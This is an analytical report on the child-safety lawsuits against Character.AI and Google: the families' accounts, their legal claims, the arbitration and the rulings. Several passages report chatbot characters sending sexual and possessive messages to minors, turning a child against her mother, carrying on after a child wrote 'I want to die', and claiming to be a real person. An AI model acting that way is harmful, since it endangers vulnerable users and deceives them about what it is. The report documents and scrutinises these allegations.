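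The part of her final note that Tangermann quotes expresses despair about her life and a wish for a new start. She may have meant this literally, as a life in another reality, but people who have never heard of shifting also write such things. The journals are good evidence that Juliana was interested in shifting, but much weaker evidence that she died in order to join a character.

### What Character.AI said

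Before the parents sued, Lawrence told the Post that the company could not comment on potential litigation but took users' safety very seriously. In September 2025, the company gave a fuller statement in response to all three new suits, saying that its "hearts go out to the families." It said it was saddened to hear of Juliana's death and offered her family its deepest sympathies.

It also said, "We invest tremendous resources in our safety program", but gave no figure. It cited self-harm resources, a separate version of the app for under-18s and a feature called Parental Insights, and said that ConnectSafely, an online safety organisation, reviewed new features before their release. The teenage version and Parental Insights both came out more than a year after Juliana died. The statement did not address what Hero or the other characters had written to her.

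Google again denied any role in Character.AI's models and added that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, set the age ratings in its app store.

"Condolences don't bring my daughter back," Montoya told CBS News. She wanted the company to admit wrongdoing, build better safeguards and bring in a human whenever a user mentioned suicide. By then the app displayed a message that help was available, but she did not think this was enough. When 60 Minutes reporters tested the app that December and wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared. They closed it and kept chatting for as long as they liked, still expressing distress.

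Montoya made the same argument to the Colorado legislature in 2026. Governor Jared Polis later signed a law limiting how chatbots may interact with children, but she told CBS News that it did too little for children and protected the AI companies instead.

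## What did the families of "Nina" in New York and "T.S." in Colorado say happened to them?

Nina and T.S. both survived. Nina's mother, P.J., said that her daughter attempted suicide after losing access to Character.AI. T.S.'s parents, E.S. and K.S., said that their daughter got onto the app despite strict parental controls and that characters there drew her into obscene conversations.

Far less of these girls' chats is public than of Juliana's. The Social Media Victims Law Center told both stories in its press release announcing the lawsuits but quoted no messages. Gold quoted several from Nina's complaint. Gibbs Mura, another law firm, quotes a few more words from each complaint in *Character.AI Child Safety Risks & Injuries* (2026), a web page seeking clients. That page is a weaker source because it dates Juliana's death to 2025 instead of 2023. Together, the three sources quote five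 messages from Nina's chats and none from T.S.'s.

### Nina and the characters

Nina lived in Saratoga County, New York, and loved storytelling. P.J. knew that Nina was using Character.AI, but the parents in the other three lawsuits said they discovered the app only later. According to the law center, P.J. believed that the chatbots were designed to help with creative writing and that the app was rated suitable for children as young as 12. The lawyers said Character.AI and Google had marketed it that way.

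Her belief about creative writing was understandable, because a chat with a character can work like a story that two authors take turns writing. A parent who glanced at the screen might well have seen a story.

It is less clear which age rating P.J. saw. In the same release, the law center gave the age as 12 when telling Nina's story but said the Google Play rating presented the app as safe from 13. Apple's rating was also 12 until July 2024, according to the Texas families. The discrepancy could matter to P.J.'s claim that Google's rating misled her.

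Some of the characters Nina talked with came from children's books such as the *Harry Potter* series. According to the complaint, they made sexual remarks and told her that she and her body belonged to them. The law center said the characters also engaged her in sexually explicit role play. The quoted messages are possessive, sexual and plainly unsuitable for a child, but they are not explicit, so the claim of explicit role play depends for now on the lawyers' description.

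Nina was 14 when she received these messages, according to Gibbs Mura, and 15 when her mother sued. Gold placed the sexual conversations in the weeks before Nina's suicide attempt, but Gibbs Mura wrote that the abuse had gone on for months. Neither gave a date for her first chat.

Gold reported that, according to the complaint, another character accused P.J. of mistreating Nina and called her "not a good mother". J.F.'s characters had made similar remarks about his parents, often in reply to small complaints. Gold did not report what Nina had written beforehand, so it is unclear whether she had described something serious or an ordinary argument. Either way, the character had only Nina's side of the story, and it judged P.J. without suggesting that Nina talk to another adult.

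P.J. had also limited Nina's time on the app. Once, when the app was about to lock, Nina told a character, "I want to die". Her mother alleged that the chatbot only continued the conversation.

How serious the failure was depends partly on when Nina wrote that message. The app did not have its helpline pop-up until about October 2024. If she wrote the message after that, the pop-up failed to respond to a very plain statement.

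The law center also said that Nina withdrew from her family and friends, but it gave no examples. One sentence in its release seems about to explain the change but breaks off after the words "as the chatbots began". No teacher, friend or doctor has publicly described her withdrawal.

### What happened when Nina lost the app

By December 2024, P.J. was struggling with Nina's constant desire to use Character.AI. That month P.J. read about the death of Sewell Setzer, Garcia's son, and decided to block the app permanently. Nina attempted suicide shortly afterwards.

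Gold's account of the complaint and the law center's account give these events in the same order. The law center's release is the only source for Nina's note, in which she wrote that "those ai bots made me feel loved."

The crisis came after the conversations had stopped, so P.J. blamed the app for making her daughter dependent on it, as well as for what the characters had written. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *tracker of tort lawsuits v ai companies* (2025), which lists the case as No. 1:25-cv-01295, summarises the main allegation as "foreseeable harmful dependency" leading to attempted self-harm. On this theory, even a character that was always kind to Nina could have harmed her if she became so attached to it that losing it put her in danger.

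The lawyers attributed the dependence to the app's design. In all three of the 2025 lawsuits, they alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to seem human by using emojis, typing errors and emotional language. A program has no need to make typing errors, so a reader may take one as a sign that a person is typing. The lawyers also said that free access and familiar characters attracted children and won their trust. These allegations are about the product in general and do not show which features affected Nina.

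Her note is better evidence of attachment, because it contains her own words. In the part that the lawyers released, she wrote that the bots had made her feel loved, and did not say that a character had told her to die. She had just lost access to the bots. The message she sent as the app was about to lock is also consistent with attachment, since it suggests that even a temporary loss of access distressed her.

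That message could also mean that Nina was already suicidal while she was using the app, for reasons that had little to do with the time limit. In that case, the block would have added to an existing crisis. The sexual conversations and conflict with her mother about the phone could also have contributed. The lawyers quoted only one clause of the note, and the rest might make her reasons clearer.

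Some evidence suggests that other teenagers become distressed when away from the app. Gibbs Mura cites a Drexel University study of posts by teenagers dependent on Character.AI. The researchers found signs of all six components of behavioural addiction, including emotional withdrawal. This makes P.J.'s account more plausible. But the study looked at teenagers who already had a problem, so it cannot show how common such a reaction is, and distress is much less severe than a suicide attempt.

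P.J.'s decision to block the app was a reasonable response to what she had read. She had little reason to expect that removing what she had thought was a writing aid would endanger her daughter. If dependence on the app was the cause, parents in her position needed to know that stopping suddenly could be risky and that a child might need close support afterwards. The same concern applied to many more families in November 2025, when Character.AI stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters.

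According to the law center, Nina has stopped using Character.AI, is "back to her old self" and does not intend to use it again. This account comes from her own lawyers, but they had little reason to exaggerate her recovery, since a lasting injury would usually support a larger claim. They did not say what treatment she received or how long she took to recover. Less than ten months passed between the attempt and the lawsuit.

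Her recovery is consistent with the app being the main problem, but also with her having received good care for a depression with several causes. J.F. lost access to the app too, and his condition did not improve. Together, the two cases suggest that removing the app does not have a predictable effect, at least for a child who is already seriously unwell.

### How T.S. got past the parental controls

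T.S. lived in Larimer County, Colorado. She had a medical condition and needed a smartphone to run what the law center called "life-saving health apps". Her parents worried about social media but could not refuse to give her a phone.

They tried to restrict it instead. According to the law center, E.S. and K.S. blocked internet and app access with Google Family Link, a tool that lets parents limit screen time, control apps and filter content. They also vetted every app T.S. asked for.

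T.S. used Character.AI anyway. The law center blamed "device and app backdoors", which it said made it nearly impossible to keep such products out of the home, but it did not say what these workarounds were or which one T.S. used. Gibbs Mura's summary of the complaint mentions her parents' extensive efforts to monitor and restrict her internet use, but does not explain how she got around them.

The app's age rating had let it past J.F.'s parental controls, but that probably does not fully explain how it got past E.S. and K.S. They checked each app individually, so a low rating would not have been enough without their approval, and nothing in the law center's account suggests that they gave it.

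T.S. may also have reached Character.AI through its website, either in a browser or on a web page that opened inside an app her parents had approved. She may have found a fault in the controls or a setting that turned them off, or she could have used a different device, such as a friend's phone. The phrase "device and app backdoors" fits the use of a different device less well than the other explanations, but it is too vague to show which is correct.

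How T.S. reached the characters matters because her parents also blamed Google. Gold reported that two of the three new complaints alleged that Family Link failed to protect the children and led their parents to believe the app was safe. T.S.'s complaint is almost certainly one of them. If she got through a gap in Family Link on her own phone, that would support the allegation. But if she used a device that Family Link didn't cover, she could have reached the characters even though the tool worked as Google intended.

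Her parents' experience weakens a common response to these lawsuits, that parents should supervise their children's phones more closely. If the law center's account is accurate, E.S. and K.S. did more than most parents would. The medical condition also ruled out the simplest precaution, taking the phone away.

### What T.S.'s parents found in August 2025

E.S. and K.S. discovered in August 2025 that their daughter had been using Character.AI, and they sued on 15 September. The law center said that chatbots imitating human behaviour held obscene conversations with her that left her feeling isolated and confused.

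Gibbs Mura attributes slightly stronger language to the complaint, writing that the chatbot "refused to take no for an answer" and exposed T.S. to "deeply disturbing, graphic, and obscene" content. The first phrase implies that she objected and the character carried on, as J.F. and Juliana's parents also alleged. But that phrase may be Gibbs Mura's paraphrase, and the page does not reproduce the exchange.

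As with B.R., the public accounts leave out the characters' names, who began the conversations and how often they took place. They also leave out when T.S. started using the app and how her parents found out, and they contain no mention of self-harm, a suicide attempt or a diagnosis. Her parents described the harm as the sexual content itself and its effect on how she felt, which is less severe than what the families of J.F., Juliana and Nina reported. It is also harder to check from outside, because there was no hospital stay or police report to compare with the chats.

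Sources disagree about T.S.'s age. The law center and Gibbs Mura give it as 13, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World gives it as 12. She may have been 12 during at least some of the conversations and 13 when her parents sued, just as Nina was apparently 14 and then 15. The tracker's list of legal claims supports this. Of the three lawsuits filed in September 2025, only T.S.'s includes a claim under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on collecting personal information from children under 13. The Texas case, which involved 11-year-old B.R., also included one.

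When T.S. used the app matters more than her exact age, because her parents found the app eight months after Character.AI promised a separate, more strictly filtered model for under-18s. The other families in the four lawsuits described conversations from 2024 or earlier, before or around the time the company announced its main protections for teenagers.

If T.S. had the obscene conversations in the summer of 2025, on an account that gave her real age, they would be evidence that the new filters did not work. If she had them before the change, they would suggest a problem with the older version of the app. If she had registered as an adult, they would suggest a lack of effective age checks. Character.AI's records of her account and chats could show when the conversations took place and what age she gave.

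## What legal claims did the families make, and why did they sue Google too?

The families claimed that a badly made product had harmed their children. Fortune (2026) summarized their claims as negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability. A.F. and A.R. made ten claims in the Texas complaint, and their lawyers reused most of them in the three 2025 suits. The families also sued Google, alleging that it had helped create the app, supplied the computing power it ran on and misled parents about the app's safety.

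### The claims and the facts behind them

The first count, defective design, is a strict product liability claim, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Texas families said the app was defective because it imitated people and lacked adequate safeguards for children. They argued in their complaint that Character.AI had safer options, including limiting the app to adults, charging every user the subscription fee to keep children out, offering parental controls, and stopping characters from using words like "I" and "me". The last change would have spoiled the app for adults too, since a character that cannot say "I" can hardly play a part. Limiting the app to adults was more realistic, and Character.AI came close to doing so in November 2025.

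In the count for failure to warn, the families alleged that the company knew of dangers that parents could not see and did not tell them. They argued that the app's higher age rating in 2024 showed that a warning was feasible. A.F. alleged that she had relied on the earlier 12+ rating "in allowing J.F. to download it", but she also said she did not know he had the app. The statements are consistent only if she meant that she trusted such ratings when she set his phone to accept any app rated 12+ or below.

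Two negligence counts made the same allegations as the product liability claims, but required proof that a reasonable company would have acted differently. To support them, the families relied mainly on the founders' experience at Google, where executives had refused to release similar chatbots. The negligence counts also gave the families a fallback if a court decided the app was not legally a product.

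Negligence per se means breaking a law meant to protect people like the victim. The families relied on laws against sexually abusing or soliciting minors and offered the sexual chats as evidence. The 2025 suits added obscenity. The lawyers' summary of the Texas claims also mentions unlicensed mental health services and inciting a minor to violence, but the count itself covers only sexual abuse and solicitation and names no statute. The families alleged that the company had "knowingly" designed a sexualised product, which is much harder to prove than a failure to filter one.

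Each suit also included a claim under a state consumer-protection law. In Texas, the families alleged that characters insisted they were real people, contradicting the on-screen disclaimer. Characters labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist" claimed expertise in specific treatments, and the families believed the company had never tested them against a licensed therapist. The families cited the cost of therapy and disrupted schooling as the resulting losses.

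Two claims concern data. A.R. alleged that the company collected B.R.'s information without asking her. This claim falls under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, which requires verifiable consent from a parent. J.F. was too old for COPPA to cover, but both Texas families also claimed unjust enrichment, alleging that the company had trained its model on the children's private messages and should not keep the benefit. They quoted its terms of service, which gave it a perpetual licence to use what people wrote "for any Character.AI-related purpose". Two children's chats can have added very little to the value of a model with millions of users, so this claim mattered mainly for the court orders it might support, such as an order to delete the model.

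The families claimed intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct. They said that targeting children with a technology the defendants knew to be dangerous met that standard. Judge Conway dismissed this claim from Garcia's case in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The lawyers still included it for T.S. and Nina four months later.

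Only Juliana's parents claimed wrongful death. They also brought a survival claim, which covers claims Juliana could have brought had she lived. The Texas complaint also contains two requests for "wrongful death damages", although J.F. and B.R. were both alive. The lawyers probably copied the wording from Garcia's complaint.

The table compares the counts that ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists for each lawsuit.

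| Claim | Texas case | Peralta case | T.S. case | Nina case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence per se | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aiding and abetting, against Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unjust enrichment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State consumer-protection law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
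| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Children's data (COPPA) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fraudulent concealment and misrepresentation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongful death and survival | No | Yes | No | No |

### The design theory

The families argued that the app harmed children partly by seeming human. The Texas families alleged that Character.AI exploited the ELIZA effect, the tendency to see human intelligence in chatbots. The effect is named after ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that convinced many people it was a human psychotherapist. While a reply loads, Character.AI shows the three dots that usually mean a person is typing. Its characters stutter and write "Uhm" and "Heh", and the chat window looks like an ordinary messaging app.

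The company later gave the characters voices, first for subscribers in November 2023 and then for everyone in about March 2024. It added spoken calls in June 2024. The lawyers said the voices made the experience more realistic for children like J.F. and B.R. But the conversations that J.F.'s and Juliana's parents found had ended by early November 2023, so the voices could have played little or no part in what happened to either of them.

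The app displayed a notice saying the characters were not real. To argue that this was not enough, the families cited a Google research paper that the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had co-written about LaMDA, an experimental chatbot they had worked on. According to the paper, people extend social expectations to human-like programs "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". This is some of the best evidence for the design theory, because it shows that the founders had reason to doubt that a notice would be enough. After the company reworded the notice in late 2024, a tester asked a character about it, and the character replied that it was "a real person" and that the notice might be part of an update.

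Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project is one of the Texas families' lawyers. In Futurism's *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges*, she said a chatbot that agrees very readily with users comes to seem like a "trusted ally", unlike a parent, who will sometimes disagree.

The families also blamed how the company trained its model, alleging that the training text included toxic and sexual material. The company then fed users' conversations back into training, which it called a "closed-loop strategy". The families said it had put user engagement ahead of safety.

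The families saw a motive in Character.AI's finances. By their figures, the app cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 subscribers paying roughly $10 each, which would bring in less than $1.4 million. They concluded that the real value lay in users' data and in what a large technology company might pay for the business. But many start-ups lose money while they grow, so the figures show only that Character.AI needed more than subscriptions, not that it trained characters to make children dependent. Its training records would be better evidence, because they could show whether it rewarded replies that kept people talking.

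According to the theory, teenagers are especially likely to become dependent on such an app because the parts of the brain that control impulses and weigh risks are still developing. A dependent child spends more time with the characters and less with family and friends. When a character then writes something sexual, hostile or despairing, the child trusts it and has fewer people around to contradict it.

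J.F.'s story, as his mother told it, includes all these steps, while Nina's is mostly about dependence. The parents of B.R. and T.S. needed this theory less. An obscene conversation can harm a 12-year-old who is not attached to the character, so they could have argued simply that the company failed to filter its characters' messages.

### Why the families called the app a product

Strict product liability covers defective goods, but it is much harder to apply to ideas or information. The Texas families therefore argued that Character.AI was a product like any other. The company marketed it to millions of people, who downloaded identical copies from app stores. Shazeer had described Character.AI in an interview as "a product first company".

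His remark shows how the company talked about its business, but it does not settle the legal question. The point that every user downloads an identical copy of the app is stronger, but the messages J.F. read were unique to his conversations. The families therefore needed a court to treat those messages as a result of the app's design, much as a crash can result from the design of a car's brakes.

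The families also had to prepare for a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. If someone writes a defamatory comment on a forum, the victim can usually sue the writer but not the forum. The protection does not extend to an "information content provider". Plaintiffs in a suit against OpenAI, quoted in Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, define that term as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The Texas families said Character.AI was an information content provider because its model wrote the characters' replies.

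Users had created most of the characters, however, so the company might have argued that those users were partly responsible for what the characters wrote. The families said that the model generates everything a character says except the greeting, and that creators cannot see other people's conversations with their characters.

The lawyers supported this with tests. In June 2024 a tester created a character based on Beth Dutton from the television series *Yellowstone* and specified that she would never kiss anyone, but she kissed the user after a few exchanges. Another character told a story on request, although her creator had written that she would never agree to tell one.

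These tests show that a creator could not reliably control a character. Creators may still have had some influence, since a description that invites sexual role play presumably makes such role play more likely. But the words "in whole or in part" mean the families did not have to prove the company was solely responsible. According to Bloomberg Government, no defendant had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot cases by October 2025.

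Character.AI instead argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment right to free speech barred the lawsuit, as it had barred similar claims over other media, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech organisation FIRE. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that users also have a right to receive what chatbots write. If the law did not protect this output, she said, a government could forbid chatbots to express particular political views. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh objected that "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative", and that juries should not decide whether a work like *Romeo and Juliet* portrays suicide unreasonably.

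Bergman, the families' lawyer, answered that a chatbot's output does not communicate anyone's thoughts and is "purely a process of statistical correlation". Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, argued more narrowly that even if the output is speech, some speech, including incitement and threats, has no constitutional protection. Her argument seems safer for the families because a court could hold the company responsible for sexual messages to a child without denying protection to everything a chatbot writes. Volokh's objection is stronger against claims that a character was too affectionate or agreed with a child too readily.

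Bergman's answer also appears to conflict with the families' position on Section 230, which was that the law didn't protect the company because the characters' words were its own content. Bergman said the First Amendment didn't protect those words because they expressed nobody's thoughts. Both can be true if a company can be responsible for what its machine produces without using it to express an idea. Treating the app as a product makes that position easier to defend, because a carmaker's liability for faulty brakes doesn't depend on what it meant to express.

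### Age ratings and Family Link

The Texas families said that the app's Apple rating rose from 12+ to 17+ in about July 2024, and that Character.AI changed its content settings at around the same time. In reviews from July and August, users complained that the app had been far more graphic before. The families treated these complaints as evidence that their children had used a more explicit version than the one rated 17+.

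In September 2025, Google Play rated the app "Teen" and still offered it to 13-year-olds, more than a year after Apple's store had raised its rating to 17+. According to the lawsuit, CBS News reported that month, both stores had rated the app suitable from age 12 until recently. The Social Media Victims Law Center gave Google's rating as 13 and called it fraudulent.

Google said that the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play. If so, the fraud claim is harder to prove, because Google was displaying another organisation's judgement, and the families would have had to show that Google knew the rating was wrong. According to the Texas complaint, the app also carried an "Editor's Choice" badge in Google's store. The families had a better argument about the badge, because it looks like Google's own recommendation.

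The other deception claim concerned Family Link. According to Gold, two of the complaints criticised it. These were probably T.S.'s and Nina's, since only those two include a fraud claim. T.S.'s parents also brought a product liability claim against Google alone, possibly on the grounds that Family Link was itself defective. If so, the claim would not have depended on whether Google had helped to design Character.AI.

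### The case against Google

In their other claims, the families accused Google of being either a joint maker of the app or an accomplice. According to NTD, Juliana's parents called Google "effectively a co-creator" in a sentence that also appears in the Texas complaint. To prove aiding and abetting, the families planned to show that Google knew about the danger and still gave Character.AI substantial help.

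The families' account starts at Google, where De Freitas began work on Meena in about 2017 and Shazeer later joined him to develop LaMDA. The two men wanted to release the chatbots to the public, but Google's leaders refused because the chatbots did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. The refusals are good evidence that Google knew about the risks, and they also show that its leaders decided not to do what Character.AI later did.

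The families alleged that Google got around its own rules by agreeing with the founders that they would leave temporarily, develop the technology at a separate company and later hand it over to Google. The lawyers pleaded this on information and belief, and other parts of their complaint make it less likely. They quoted Shazeer as saying that he could not "do anything fun" with language models at Google, which suggests that he left out of frustration. They also wrote that Character.AI had tried and failed to find a partner among other large technology companies. It had little reason to look for one if the founders and Google had already agreed that the technology would return to Google.

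The origin of Character.AI's model is also disputed. The families believed that it was "invented and initially built" at Google, but they also quoted Character.AI's description of its models as "built and trained from the ground up". The founders took their expertise with them when they left Google, but that does not show that they took a model.

The evidence that Google helped to run the app is stronger. In May 2023, Google's cloud business announced a partnership to supply the chips and servers on which Character.AI trained and ran its models. The families valued this at at least tens of millions of dollars. They cited a promotional video in which Myle Ott, a founding engineer at Character.AI, said that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's processors.

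The partnership covered the months when J.F. and Juliana were using the app. Google could have answered that it rents computing power to many companies and does not design what they build with it, so the families needed to show what Google knew about this particular customer. They alleged, also on information and belief, that by spring 2023 Google had studied how people used Character.AI and understood the danger.

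The largest payment came later, with the licensing deal that Shazeer and De Freitas announced to their employees on 2 August 2024, which would take them and several colleagues to Google. According to the Texas complaint, Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed in a financial filing that it had paid $2.7 billion in cash. The lawyers listed a further $410 million for "intangible assets". Michigan Public put the deal at nearly $3 billion. The families estimated that Shazeer personally received between $750 million and $1 billion. According to Bloomberg Law, the lawyers wrote in one of the 2025 complaints that the app's makers had left a billion dollars richer.

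Google did not buy Character.AI. The families said large firms use deals like the one between the two companies to acquire a start-up's staff and technology while avoiding the scrutiny that follows a merger.

The deal cannot have contributed to what happened to J.F. or Juliana, whose conversations had ended nine months earlier. It is more relevant to Nina and T.S., who were using the app after Google hired its founders. For all the families, the deal supports the claim that Google valued the technology and eventually benefited from it, but benefiting later does not show that Google helped make the product.

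Google answered the 2025 suits as it had the Texas case, saying that it and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies", Gold reported. The companies were legally separate, but "unrelated" is hard to accept because Google had hired Character.AI's founders, licensed its model and supplied its servers. Google also denied having designed or managed Character.AI's technology. This denial is more important, and nothing in the Texas complaint clearly disproves it. The families have much better evidence that Google supported the company than that it controlled the app.

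There was also a practical reason to sue Google, which could pay a judgment even if Character.AI could not. The Texas families described companies left behind by deals like this one as shells, and they believed Google's remaining financial support for Character.AI was meant to cover 18 months of winding down. They argued that only the defendants, including Google, could spread the cost of the harm.

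### What the families asked the courts to order

The Texas families asked for money to cover J.F.'s and B.R.'s suffering, medical care and lost enjoyment of life, along with the families' financial losses. They also asked for punitive damages and for triple damages under Texas consumer law. They did not name a total, stating only that more than $75,000 was at stake.

Their most far-reaching demand was that the court take Character.AI offline until the defendants showed they had fixed its defects. The order would cover adults as well as children unless the company introduced a reliable way to check users' ages. Juliana's parents asked for a similar order, NTD reported. They also wanted damages and stronger safeguards for minors, according to BOOM's *Character.AI Faces Lawsuits Linking Chatbots to Teen Harm*.

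To justify an order covering every user, the families had to argue that the danger extended well beyond their own children. In the Texas complaint, the lawyers wrote that the app was seriously harming "thousands of kids". In the later Colorado suits, they raised this to "thousands if not millions of children", as quoted in MLex's *Character Technologies, Google face claims over child safety in Colorado* (2025).

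The Texas families also proposed measures that would leave the app running. The company would have to warn parents that the app was unsuitable for minors, filter messages about self-harm and limit its use of children's data. It would also have to explain how it had collected that data and which other companies had received it.

The most severe data remedy the families sought was algorithmic disgorgement, which means deleting a model that a company built with data it had no right to use. A company cannot easily remove one child's messages from a trained model, so deletion could mean training a new one. The families also wanted the court to stop the defendants from distributing any technology derived from children's data. That could have affected Google, which had licensed Character.AI's model and, the families believed, planned to build it into its chatbot Gemini.

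## How had the courts treated the cases before they settled?

When the families settled in January 2026, no court had decided whether Character.AI was responsible for any child's injuries. A judge had sent the Texas case to arbitration in April 2025, and one child's claims returned to court that October. The only detailed ruling came in Garcia's case. Courts had issued no reported rulings in the Colorado and New York suits, which were less than four months old.

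### How the Texas case went to arbitration

On 10 March 2025 Character.AI asked the federal court in Marshall, Texas, to send J.F.'s and B.R.'s claims to arbitration because both children had accepted its terms of service. Arbitration is a private hearing that replaces a court case when a contract requires it. A.F. later attached the company's motion to her Senate testimony.

According to the motion, J.F. had to tick a box agreeing to the terms when he created his account. B.R. saw a notice next to the sign-up button saying she accepted them by continuing. A note near the top of the terms said users were giving up the right to a judge or jury. Every version of the terms since the app's launch had required arbitration of "any and all disputes".

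The motion also gave new details about the accounts. J.F. created his on 1 July 2023, using a false name and an Apple privacy service that hid his email address. B.R. created hers on 19 August 2024 without giving a name. The families' lawyers confirmed that these were the accounts in the complaint, but J.F.'s was created two or three months later than his mother believed, and B.R.'s well over a year later than hers did. If the August account was B.R.'s only one, she had been using the app for about two months when her mother discovered it, and she had joined after Apple raised the app's age rating to 17+. The company accepted that the children might have had other accounts or used the app before signing up.

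The families answered that children can usually cancel their contracts. A minor's contract is voidable, meaning it stands unless the minor rejects, or "disaffirms", it. In the complaint, each mother disaffirmed every agreement her child might have made with the defendants. The mothers added that they had never accepted the terms themselves and that any such contract with a child was unconscionable or against public policy. Character.AI replied that the mothers were suing only as their children's representatives, so the children's agreements applied.

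The next question was who would decide whether the cancellation worked. The terms contained a delegation clause, which gave "all issues" to the arbitrator, including whether the arbitration agreement was enforceable. Under a 2010 Supreme Court decision, *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson*, a court must enforce a delegation clause unless someone challenges that clause specifically, and the mothers had rejected the contracts as a whole. This seems circular, because the arbitrator's authority came from the contracts the mothers were trying to cancel.

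Character.AI had strong support on this point. It cited two federal appeals courts that had left age-based challenges to the arbitrator, and a 2002 decision in which the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, did the same with a claim of mental incapacity. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025) reports that a California judge later took a similar view. A minor had disaffirmed "all contracts" with a company, and the judge held that an arbitrator had to decide whether the disaffirmance was valid.

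The company also argued that the children could not cancel a contract while keeping its benefits. It said someone had used B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after the families sued. As evidence that the children still wanted the service, it quoted the mothers' allegations that J.F. would return to the app at the first chance and that B.R. looked for it at every opportunity. The mothers had offered these as signs of addiction.

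This argument was weaker. The motion does not identify who opened B.R.'s account, and it could have been a parent or lawyer looking for evidence. J.F. may have wanted to return to the app, but his parents had taken away the devices he used for it. In the main case the company cited, a lawsuit against Facebook, the children had kept using the site after they sued.

Google, Shazeer and De Freitas filed their own motion on the same day, as MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025) reported. They were not parties to the terms but argued that the families' claims against them still belonged in arbitration. Character.AI supported them, saying that those claims depended on the claims against it and that a court hearing them first might decide the same disputed facts without Character.AI.

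The parents responded on 25 March that the company had "buried" the arbitration clause in its terms and could not enforce it against children, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). But they agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether it was enforceable, because the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy had left them no practical choice.

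A.F. later told senators that Character.AI had made it clear that her family would otherwise be "stuck in appeals for years". That was a realistic prospect even if the judge sided with the families, because a company can appeal immediately when a court refuses to send a case to arbitration. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Coinbase v. Bielski*, the trial court has had to pause the case until that appeal ends.

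Judge Roy S. Payne issued a brief order granting requests by Character.AI, its founders and Google to arbitrate the claims, as MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025) reported on 23 April. The order's only explanation was "reasons orally assigned", meaning reasons Payne had stated aloud. He may have had little left to decide, since the parents had already agreed to let an arbitrator decide enforceability.

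The court also stayed, or paused, the lawsuit. Shazeer and De Freitas had each moved to dismiss the claims against them, according to Mealey's list of the court papers, but no ruling on either motion has been reported.

### What the arbitrator decided

Character.AI had asked for individual arbitrations, which meant J.F. and B.R. could get different results. For each child, the arbitrator would first decide whether the claims belonged in arbitration and, if they did, whether the defendants had to pay damages.

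A.F. testified that the contract capped Character.AI's liability at $100. The company's motion does not mention a cap, and an arbitrator might have refused to apply one to a child's injuries. But if the cap was valid, the family could have won and received no more than $100 from the company.

She also said that Character.AI refused to take part in an arbitration her family began to void the contract. The company must have taken part eventually, because it later deposed J.F.

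By 1 October 2025, one of the families had won a partial award, which is a decision on some of the issues in an arbitration. The family asked the court to lift the stay, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). Later that month, a magistrate judge lifted the stay for one child after the family said an arbitrator had found that the arbitration provision did not cover the claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025).

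Neither report names the child. J.F. is a reasonable guess because he had given his deposition shortly before the award, but it could have been B.R. The arbitrator's reasoning is also unclear. Mealey's wording suggests that the clause did not cover the claims, but it could also loosely describe a finding that the child had validly cancelled the contract.

According to *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2025), a September 2025 case against another company in the same federal district, *Bishop v. SZ DJI*, showed the challenge tick-box agreements face when a minor downloads an app. This suggests the Texas families' objection to the terms was at least plausible, even though the law on who should decide the issue favoured Character.AI.

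The award gave one family the right to continue in court. By then, ten months after A.F. and A.R. sued, no judge had considered whether their allegations about the app amounted to valid claims. There is no report that the other child's claims left arbitration before the settlement.

### The May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case

In Florida, the defendants asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit. In an order signed on 20 May 2025 and filed the next day, Conway found that the alleged facts, which a judge must take as true at this stage, would support most of Garcia's claims. The order is an exhibit to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025).

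Character.AI argued that its app was a service, so strict product liability did not apply. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, but that some have treated an app's design as one. In an earlier Florida case, a court had allowed a product liability claim alleging that the app of the ride-hailing company Lyft distracted a driver and caused a crash.

Conway drew the same distinction. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia alleged, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of these defects.

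That reasoning was generous to Garcia, because a lawyer can restate almost any complaint about a message as a complaint that the company failed to filter it. A later court would have had to decide when such a claim was really about the words in the message.

Conway allowed two theories against Google. The first was that it had supplied a component of the app. A component maker can be liable if its part was defective, or if it substantially helped to build the part into a product in a way that made the product defective. Google said that none of its proprietary technology was in Character.AI. Conway agreed that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not be enough. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property, AI technology and computing power.

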